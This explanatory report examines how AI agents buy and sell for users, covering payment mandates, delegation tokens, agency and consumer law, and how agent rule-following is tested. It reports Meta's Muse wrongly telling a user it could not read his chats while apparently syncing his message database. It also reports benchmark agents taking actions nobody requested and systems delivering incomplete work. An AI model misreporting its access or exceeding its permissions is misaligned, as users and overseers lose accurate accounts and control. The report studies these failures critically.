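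AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary software to do all the checking. It also limits what each company learns. The $200 maximum is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the payment network and the processor. The shop gets the Checkout Mandates, so it needn't learn that the user would have paid another dollar. But one company may play several roles, and a shop that processes its own payments could presumably see the maximum. It would be too late to raise the price of these sneakers, but the shop could charge the user more for the next pair.

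AP2's spending limits have some gaps. Its *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but a short example on the same page gives it as 100.50. Software that read a limit of 20,000 cents as 20,000 dollars would allow a hundred times too much. AP2's budget limit covers only repeated payments under one mandate, so a user with separate $200 mandates for a bicycle and a desk could still spend more than her $300 total.

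The signature in step 2 may not be the user's own, either. AP2 lets the trusted surface sign with a credential that an outside issuer gave the user, or with a key that belongs to the agent's provider. The sample data uses the provider's key, which is simpler, and a shop that trusts the provider may be satisfied with it. But in a dispute like Robb's, the evidence of the user's consent would then come from the company she was arguing with.

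AP2 leaves others to decide how disputes work, how long to keep the mandates and how to retrieve them. It also doesn't cover how the agent turns the user's words into a mandate. If she says "gold sneakers, size 9" and the agent enters a men's 9, the screen in step 2 is her only chance to notice the mistake.

### Mastercard's version, and a broader one

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, also records what a user authorized. According to *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), it links the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, says all parties to a dispute could rely on the record and each would see only the details it needs. His article is a launch announcement and has no test results. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* still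 describes the specification as a draft, version 0.1.

According to a third-party summary by Legal Context Protocol, an approval lasts about 15 minutes if the user is present for the purchase, and between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent buys alone. Thirty days is long enough for the user to forget what she allowed. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose something less tied to payments. They use three tokens, which are small signed files that another service can check:

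- An ID token identifies the user. It is the same kind that people already use when they log in to one site through another.
- An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation token, which the user signs, connects the other two. It can state the agent's goal and limits, when the permission expires, where to check whether she has withdrawn it, and where to send a log of what the agent did.

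As in IronCurtain, a language model would translate the user's plain-language instructions into formal rules. South and colleagues don't trust the instructions alone, since a term like "private emails" means different things in different contexts. They want the user to approve the rules, but warn that she may miss translation errors and that the limits can stop fitting when the task changes.

| Design | What it records | Who signs | Status |
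|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | What the agent may buy and pay, and what it bought | The user or the agent's provider, then the agent and the shop | Version 0.2 |
| Verifiable Intent | The cardholder, her instructions and the purchase | The issuer, the user and, if she is away, the agent | Draft 0.1 |
| Authenticated delegation | The user, her agent and what it may do | An identity provider and the user | Research proposal |

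### Sales between two people

None of these designs fits Priya's purchase of a used wardrobe well. AP2 is designed for sellers with a catalogue, a signed checkout and a payment processor. It links to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles the rest of an online purchase, but according to UCP the link works only if the business and the platform both declare support for it. A private seller has none of this, and Priya is paying cash.

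Like other payment controls, these mandates don't protect a seller's minimum price or address. An AP2 Payment Mandate can include a minimum amount, but it applies to what a buyer's agent pays. No standard field covers addresses, meetings or claims about availability.

AP2 allows other organizations to define new kinds of mandate, so a marketplace could add one for pickups, with the item, buyer, place and time. Checking the mandate would be harder than defining it. In a shop purchase, the shop's software does the checking, but Priya has only a chat window, so the marketplace would have to check the mandate for her and display something like "The seller has confirmed this pickup."

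The delegation token could be more useful here because it can show the other side what the agent may not do. It could record that the agent may discuss prices but the seller must confirm every sale, without revealing her $80 floor. Disclosing this limit would probably also affect whether the agent's promises bind her.

### Muse's explanation to Jason Aten

A user who wants to know why her agent did something will naturally ask it. Aten, the columnist who reported that Muse had watched his notifications, did this after Muse suggested an article about something he had discussed by text with a podcast cohost. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, Muse answered that its Mac app could read incoming notifications and had passed the information to his phone, but claimed it had no access to his chat histories. Aten looked further and found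 that Muse was syncing the Mac's message database and had reached row 187,462.

If he is right, Muse's explanation was wrong on the point that mattered most to him. The error need not have been deliberate, since the model may have had no information about what another part of the software was doing in the background. An operating system log showing which program opened which file, and when, would be far better evidence than Muse's explanation.

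The row number doesn't show who allowed the access. Aten says he never gave Muse full disk access, which a program should need to read that database. The two settings Meta has pointed to control notifications, not full disk access. A record of each prompt as Aten saw it, with his answers and their times, could probably resolve most of this. The record can also include the agent's explanation, if the system labels it as generated text and never treats it as proof of permission.

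### The record as a privacy risk

A full record of the wardrobe sale would contain the user's address, Priya's name, the evenings when somebody was home, and the lowest price the user would take, so anyone who stole it would learn more than any buyer did.

The main privacy concern that South and colleagues raise about their own design is that a company handling the logins, such as Google or Facebook, could use its central records to see which services each agent uses and build a profile of its user. The agent could use a different pseudonym at each service, or the user could show credentials that reveal only the necessary facts, without involving a central company. Both remedies make the system more complicated, and neither would help much on Facebook Marketplace, where Meta may run the agent, the marketplace and the chat.

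A log can leave out some of the personal data that the agent shares. For the address, it can store "home address, sent to Priya" and a hash of the address, while the address itself stays in the user's settings. The software should add a long random string, called a salt, to the address before hashing it, and store the salt separately. Without the salt, someone could hash every address in town and look for a match. AP2 uses salts for the same reason.

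The system can also delete the text of an old entry and keep only its hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. Chats with people who only asked about the wardrobe could be deleted after a month. Records of a purchase should last at least as long as the user can dispute the payment. UK data protection law supports this approach. But deleting records too early can also hurt the user. Robb would have been worse off if Meta had deleted the record of his setup choice before he complained.

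### Actual and apparent authority

Suppose the seller of the wardrobe hires a student to answer buyers and privately tells him not to go below $80, but he agrees to sell it to Priya for $60. Under American agency law, he lacked actual authority because he knew the seller didn't want this. But he may have had apparent authority. South and colleagues explain that a person can be responsible for an agent's acts if a reasonable outsider thinks the agent has permission, even if the person never gave it. The outsider's belief has to come from something that person did, such as the seller putting the student in charge of her messages. The $80 limit wouldn't affect what Priya could reasonably believe, because she didn't know about it.

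The deal would therefore probably bind the seller, who could then try to recover her loss from the student. The rule puts the risk on the person who chose the agent and could have supervised him.

Agency law is harder to apply to an AI agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as legal agents. For Priya, the result may well be the same, because people generally answer for what their tools do. The seller is worse off, since she can't recover anything from a program and has to look to the company that provides it. South and colleagues think it is uncertain how courts will adapt agency law to AI, and no court seems to have decided whether a consumer is bound when her AI agent breaks a limit she set privately.

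Verifiable permissions could help either the buyer or the seller. If Priya can easily see that every sale needs the seller's confirmation, she can't reasonably rely on the agent's "deal". But if the marketplace displays a broader permission than the seller intended, Priya has a stronger case that the seller is bound.

### US law on electronic agents and errors

Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. Under section 14, a contract can arise between two electronic agents, even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did, or between an electronic agent and a person. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

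So a seller can't escape the $60 deal just because software made it. But section 14 leaves the contract's terms to other law, and E-SIGN's proviso leaves open when an action counts as the user's. UETA's drafters compared an electronic agent to a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that act autonomously and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if necessary.

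Under Section 10 of UETA, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent can avoid its effect if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also promptly report the mistake, return what she received or follow reasonable instructions about it, and not have benefited from it. If Priya types $600 instead of $60 and the seller's agent instantly accepts, this rule may release her. If the agent first asked, "You're offering $600, is that right?", she would lose that protection but have a fair chance to catch the mistake.

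The rule protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's agent. It doesn't obviously help a seller whose own agent mistakenly agrees to $60. She would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is most likely to help her if Priya knew or should have known that something was wrong. A price of $60 for a $90 wardrobe wouldn't suggest that, but a price of $1 might.

Section 10 also applies when both sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one side follows it, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. South and colleagues suggest that authenticated delegation could serve as such a procedure. A shop that agreed to check mandates and then ignored a $200 maximum might therefore be unable to enforce a $225 sale. That argument is untested, and a court might not apply section 10 to an agent's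 bad decision, because the section covers changes and errors in transmission between the parties.

These are US rules, and Robb's sale took place in Ontario.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision about a chatbot's promises is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 ruling by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Another page on the airline's website said he couldn't. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about CA$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

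The tribunal in the Moffatt case found negligent misrepresentation, which means the airline carelessly gave Moffatt wrong information and he lost money by relying on it. This is narrower than the rule people often cite the decision for, that companies must honour whatever their AI promises, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. The airline also put the chatbot on its own website, whereas a personal agent comes from a company like Meta and speaks for somebody who may not know what it is writing.

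The reasoning still fits a false statement that an item is available quite well, because the harm comes from relying on the statement. If Priya rents a van for $40 after the seller's agent falsely confirms the pickup, the $40 is the kind of loss that this type of legal claim covers. She would have to show that the seller owed her a duty to be careful, which is easier to prove against an airline than against someone selling a wardrobe.

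### Payments the user didn't authorize

US law protects debit and credit card users from unauthorized payments in different ways. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which applies to debit cards and bank transfers, covers a payment that someone else makes without the consumer's actual authority if she gets no benefit from it. It excludes payments by someone to whom she gave her card or login, unless she has told the bank that person no longer has permission. The official commentary applies the exclusion even when that person exceeds what she allowed. So if a user gives a friend her debit card to spend up to $200 on a bicycle and he spends $225, the bank needn't refund her.

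A bank could make the same argument about an AI agent she connected to her account. It isn't settled whether the agent, or the company behind it, counts as a "person" under these rules. A signed mandate with a $200 maximum would be good evidence that she never authorized $225, but it may not help her against the bank if the exclusion applies.

For credit cards, federal law limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use counts as unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. An agent that pays with a card she gave it will often appear to have authority. With either kind of card, the bank could also argue that she benefited because she received the bicycle.

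She would have a stronger case if a stranger hijacked the agent through prompt injection and sent himself the money, since she got nothing for it. Even then, the bank might argue that she had given the agent access. With a payment token that blocks a $225 payment, she wouldn't need to make any of these arguments. She should also report a suspicious payment quickly. For debit cards, if she waits more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement, she can lose her protection against later unauthorized payments.

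### The UK regulator's position

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treats Muse as a consumer product whose provider must follow consumer law. Meta changed its terms before the UK launch, but in TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’*, CMA chief executive Sarah Cardell says the authority now needs to examine how Muse works in practice and will act if it has concerns.

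That could matter to a user who wants compensation from Meta. If a provider's terms made users pay for every mistake its agent made, the CMA could challenge them, and even without a challenge, an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer in the UK. But Cardell's statement doesn't cover whether a seller must honour a promise that the seller's agent made to a buyer.

UK consumer law mostly regulates businesses. A shop that uses an agent to talk to customers is responsible for what the agent tells them, much as it is for what its staff say. Someone selling her own wardrobe isn't a business, so Priya would have fewer rights against her and would mainly rely on ordinary contract law.

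### A wardrobe promised for $60

Suppose the seller's agent writes "Deal, $60" to Priya, although the floor is $80. The likely result under US law depends on what else happened:

| What else happened | Likely result | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote under the seller's name, and Priya knew of no limit | The seller is probably bound at $60 | Whether courts will use agency law or treat the agent as a tool |
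| The agent had told Priya that the seller must approve any sale | Probably no contract yet | Whether a later "deal" from the agent can override that notice |
| Every message carried the label "Sent by AI" | The seller is probably still bound | How far buyers may trust an agent they know is software |
| Priya tricked the agent with "the seller has already approved $60" | Priya probably can't enforce the deal | Where hard bargaining with software becomes deception |
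| The seller read the chat and wrote "See you Tuesday" | The seller has probably accepted the deal herself | Little, if she had seen the price |

In the first case, the amounts are small, though they would be much larger for a car. If a similar wardrobe costs $90, Priya could claim the $30 difference, plus reasonable extra costs such as a $15 van deposit. A seller who refuses Priya and sells to somebody else for $90 would have $45 left after paying that claim, compared with $60 if she keeps the agent's promise. Few people would go to court over $45, so the seller might lose only her good rating.

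Whether the seller can get anything back from the agent's provider is a separate question that depends largely on the provider's terms. The record would help her most here. If it shows that the system had stored a floor of $80 and still let the agent accept $60, she has good evidence that the product failed. If she only mentioned the floor in a chat, the provider can reply that she never set one.

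## How do the limits work together in one sale, and how can they be tested?

Suppose a user lists her road bicycle at $300 and leaves the sale to her agent. Buyers pay cash and pick up the bicycle themselves, so she keeps the whole price.

### The specification

The user fills in a short form, and the system shows her the result before it takes effect:

- Item: one road bicycle, listed at $300 until next Sunday at 8 pm
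- Price: nothing below $250 after deductions; counteroffers of $280 or more
- Accepting an offer: ask me first
- Meetings: ask me first, and ask again if the person, place or time changes
- Place: the library's main entrance; never my home address
- My availability: tell buyers only what I've confirmed, and when I confirmed it
- No answer from me: treat it as a no

The agent may answer questions and make counteroffers without asking the seller. With each counteroffer, it tells the buyer that the seller still has to approve the sale. The language model does not have the home address or the $250 floor, which is in the policy check.

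### Six messages from one buyer

On Saturday morning, a buyer called Marta writes to the agent. The marketplace labels each reply as written by an AI.

| Marta's message | Check | What the agent says | What the user sees | What the system records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 10:05 am: "Would you take 230?" | $230 is below the floor; a counteroffer of $280 is allowed | "Not for $230. The seller would consider $280, and she approves every sale herself." | Nothing until the evening summary | Both offers and the floor in force |
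| 10:20 am: "260, cash" | $260 is above the floor, but accepting it needs her confirmation | "I'll put $260 to her. When could you collect it?" | Nothing yet | Offer of $260, not accepted |
| 10:24 am: "What's your address?" | The specification forbids sharing it | "She meets buyers in a public place in the centre. I'll send the exact spot once she's confirmed a time." | Nothing until the summary | Address requested; general location sent |
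| 10:31 am: "Sunday at 3?" | Her calendar is free, but only she can confirm | "That may be possible. I've asked her, and I'll let you know by 2 pm." | Marta, 22 ratings; $260 cash; library entrance; Sunday, 3:00 to 3:20 pm | Full prompt; "Confirm" at 12:10 pm |
| Sunday, 12:40 pm: "Could we do 4:30 instead?" | 4:30 is outside the approved window | "I've asked her. Please don't set off until I've confirmed." | "4:30 to 4:50 pm (was 3:00 to 3:20)", then the unchanged terms | Old approval ended; "Confirm" at 12:52 pm |
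| 4:31 pm: "I'm outside, are you there?" | She last confirmed at 3:54 pm | "At 3:54 she confirmed she'd be at the library's main entrance from 4:30. I can't tell whether she's there yet, so I'm calling her." | A phone call saying that Marta has arrived | The claim, its source and the call |

Marta can infer from the first two replies that the floor is probably between $230 and $260. The agent could hide this by asking the seller about $230 too, but then the seller would have to answer a question she had already settled.

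The agent held the $260 offer for eleven minutes so that the user could approve the price, buyer, place and time in one prompt. If Marta hadn't suggested a time within half an hour, the agent would have asked the user to approve the price alone. After the user tapped "Confirm", the software told Marta that the seller had accepted $260 and, for the first time, told her where to meet.

The agent sent a last check at 3:50, before Marta set off on her 20-minute trip to the library, and received the confirmation at 3:54. When Marta writes that she's outside, the agent names the entrance again because she may be waiting at the wrong door.

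The user answers the call and says she's by the bike racks, and the agent passes that on as her words. Marta pays, and the user taps "Sold", which ends the agent's permission. The sale interrupted the user four times, including the call. At fifty cents an interruption, that is $2 on a $260 sale.

### The buyer who didn't wait

There was a good buyer before Marta. On Friday at 6:10 pm, Luis offered $290 and wanted to collect the bicycle at 7:30 because he was leaving on a cycling trip the next day. The agent sent the user a confirmation request and told Luis he'd have an answer by 7:00. The user was in a cinema with her phone off. At 7:00 the agent wrote, "I haven't heard from her, so I can't confirm tonight," and Luis bought a different bicycle. When the user tapped "Confirm" at 9:15, the screen showed that the request had expired.

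She lost $30 and two days because of the limits. Letting the agent accept anything above $280 wouldn't have helped, because she also has to confirm the meeting. If the agent had confirmed 7:30 by itself, Luis would have waited at the library while she was watching a film.

When she listed the bicycle, she could have let the agent share a few times, such as Saturday from 8 to 9 am, and confirm meetings at the library within them. Luis might then have been able to come before he left. This exception is reasonable for a public place, though she would have to keep those hours free. Otherwise, she can accept the occasional loss. If she is slow to answer in 30% of sales, a third of those buyers leave, and each lost buyer costs her $30, she loses an average of $3 a sale.

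### Three numbers to report together

A developer can test this specification by having another language model play the buyer in hundreds of sales. Each simulated buyer gets a private maximum price and some free times, and the developer then compares what the agent did with the specification. Three measures matter:

- The violation rate is the share of test deals in which the agent broke at least one limit.
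- The rate of needless questions is the share of its questions to the user that the specification didn't require.
- The share of deals completed counts only deals that were possible, meaning the buyer would pay at least $250 and could meet when the user was free.

A developer has to report all of them, as three examples of useless agents show. Suppose each sale has 40 routine replies and two actions that need confirmation, and the simulated user reads every prompt and answers immediately.

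| Agent | Violation rate | Needless questions | Deals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns down every buyer | 0% | None | 0% |
| Asks before every message | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Agrees to everything | Nearly 100% | None | 100% |

Each of them gets a perfect score on two measures. The simulated user should also sometimes be slow to reply, as the real user was on Friday. Otherwise, asking a question never loses a deal, and the test favours agents that ask too much.

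Researchers rarely measure whether agents ask their users needless questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics, including one for following rules and one for how much harm violations cause, but none for these questions. It leaves safety out of its overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends against a single combined score, and advises setting the minimum acceptable results before the test. It lists, as a separate measure, forbidden actions that the agent attempted and the system blocked. This matters for an agent with a policy check. If the agent tries to send the home address in 20 sales and the check stops it every time, the violation rate is zero, but the address stays private only as long as the check has no gaps.

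### What 98% compliance means over 50 deals

An agent that keeps every limit in 98% of deals sounds reliable. But if the deals are independent, the chance of 50 deals without a violation is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If an agent complies with every limit in 98% of sales, someone who sells 50 things has a 64% chance of at least one violation. For a 95% chance of 50 sales without a violation, the agent needs to comply in about 99.9% of sales. The company behind the agent also has to consider the total, since a million sales at the 98% rate would include 20,000 with a broken limit.

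Real failures may cluster. In an extreme case, the agent could fail in every deal for 2% of users, perhaps because of how they write their addresses, and never for anyone else. Average compliance would still be 98%, but 98% of users would complete 50 deals without a failure. The developer should look at which deals failed as well as how many.

An agent that sometimes violates its limits can also pass a test without a single violation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of no violations in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So after 300 clean runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a user with 50 deals would still have a 39% chance of at least one violation.

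As a rule of thumb, n runs without a violation rule out violation rates above 3/n, so showing that violations happen in fewer than one deal in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs. The runs also have to be independent. Repeating 30 scripted conversations 100 times each gives 3,000 runs, but these are weak evidence of how the agent behaves with buyers unlike those in the scripts.

### τ-bench and pass^k

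*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of how reliably agents follow rules over repeated runs. A language model plays a customer with private instructions, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging a lamp. The agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing orders. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct result and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. The original version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

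Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^1 is 6/8 = 75%, but pass^4 is only 15/70 = 21%.

Programmers often use the similar-looking pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same eight attempts, pass@4 is 100%, because any four of them include a success. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the gap between one attempt and pass@k reveals solutions that a model can produce, but not consistently. Pass@k is useful for code because a programmer can discard the failures, but a selling agent can't take back a message it has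 sent with the user's address in it.

GPT-4o, the best model in the original paper, completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61⁸). The real figure was much higher because GPT-4o's failures clustered in some tasks, while it succeeded nearly every time on others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) shows this clustering by separating tasks that an agent solves every time, sometimes or never.

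τ-bench scores the result, so an agent can pass even if it processed a return without asking the customer to confirm. In the bicycle sale, "sold to Marta for $260" would look correct even if the agent had accepted her offer without asking the user and had sent her the user's home address. A marketplace test adapted from τ-bench therefore has to check every message and approval as well as the final state.

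Second, an agent can do well on a test without relying much on the rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy, GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because the retail rules were close to common sense. On the airline tasks, which had more unusual rules, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Most agents would turn down $50 for a $300 bicycle even if the user had set no price floor, so a test should include offers just below the floor, such as $249, and limits that no agent could guess.

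### Results since then

Later models do much better. *τ-knowledge*, a May 2026 post by Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports that leading models now regularly complete over 80% of tasks in the older retail, airline and telecom tests. Barres, who leads the current work, lists several extensions, including one that lets the customer take actions too and one for voice calls.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added banking tasks in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 documents. In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of them in one attempt and 9.3% in all four attempts. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, but gives no results for repeated attempts. A seller's specification is much shorter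 than a bank's rulebook, so the same models would probably follow it better than these scores suggest. Sierra found one common error that is still relevant: many models did what the customer wanted and then added something without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a request for a new card.

All these scores combine violations with other failures. An agent fails the task whether it wrongly refuses a refund or wrongly grants one. Rabanser and colleagues measured violations separately. They ran 15 models, dating from 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each of 26 airline tasks, leaving out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Another model then checked the conversations for unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and cases where the agent gave in to customers who tried to get around the policy.

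The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, which is another reason to let ordinary software do the arithmetic. Consistency improved less, and models still responded differently when the researchers reworded an instruction. A developer should therefore test "nothing below $250" and "I won't go lower than 250" as separate cases.

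On Princeton University's public leaderboard for these tasks, Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.5 a compliance score of 93.6%. If violations were independent, GPT-5.5 would have less than a 4% chance of completing 50 cases without one. An earlier copy of the leaderboard, Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, lists scores from 67% to 99% for 13 agents. Even a perfect score couldn't rule out a violation rate of 2%, because 26 tasks run five times each give only 130 runs.

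An agent can also be consistent by being wrong every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at analytical tasks in which they had to decide whether to proceed, take another route or stop. On the tasks that called for another route, 11 of 13 agents got at least one attempt wrong on every task. On the tasks where it should have stopped, GPT-6 Astra was fully consistent, solving each one either every time or never. A selling agent that always overlooks postage would be just as consistent, but its mistake is easier to find and fix than one that appears in one sale out of fifty.

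The newest successor, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), requires AI systems to build a customer-service agent for a client. The systems told the client almost nothing and delivered the first design that ran. A developer who has an AI write a selling agent should expect some limits to be missing.

### Simulated buyers and real ones

τ-bench's customers are language models, and people behave differently. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 original tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, running on GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

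The simulated customers were more polite than people, gave more information at once and complained less. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to act more like the people in their study, some of its habits improved, but it resembled people less overall.

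Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the choice of simulator alone could change an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Simulated customers made the agent look worse on some tasks and better on others. On tasks where it had failed all five times with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of the first difference is expected, because tasks chosen for five straight failures would probably go better on another try with any customer.

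The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The simulators were also a less reliable guide to the first group. A selling agent could misread some buyers' offers more often than others', and a test with only one style of simulated buyer would not reveal this. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, an extension of τ-bench that gives simulated customers different personalities, which should help somewhat.

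Neither study involved a marketplace, where the gap could well be larger. A customer returning a water bottle wants the agent to succeed, but a buyer wants a lower price and may bluff, stop replying or fail to turn up. A simulated buyer that politely gives its offer, full name and preferred time in one message would not test how the agent handles "still avail?" followed by "ok 8 then".

Real buyers are useful for showing how people write, but they are less useful for judging whether the agent kept its limits. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic scoring had marked as failures. Scoring errors may explain some of the disagreement, but a buyer who gets a $250 bicycle for $200 will also say the sale went well. The developer should have people play the buyers, then check the agent's actions against the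 user's specification.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Simulation is fairly cheap: in 2024, one τ-bench retail conversation cost $0.61 for the agent and simulated customer together, so 3,000 would have cost about $1,800. Finding people is harder. If 100 people each try to buy the bicycle and the agent breaks no limits, the developer can rule out only violation rates above about 3% for similar buyers.
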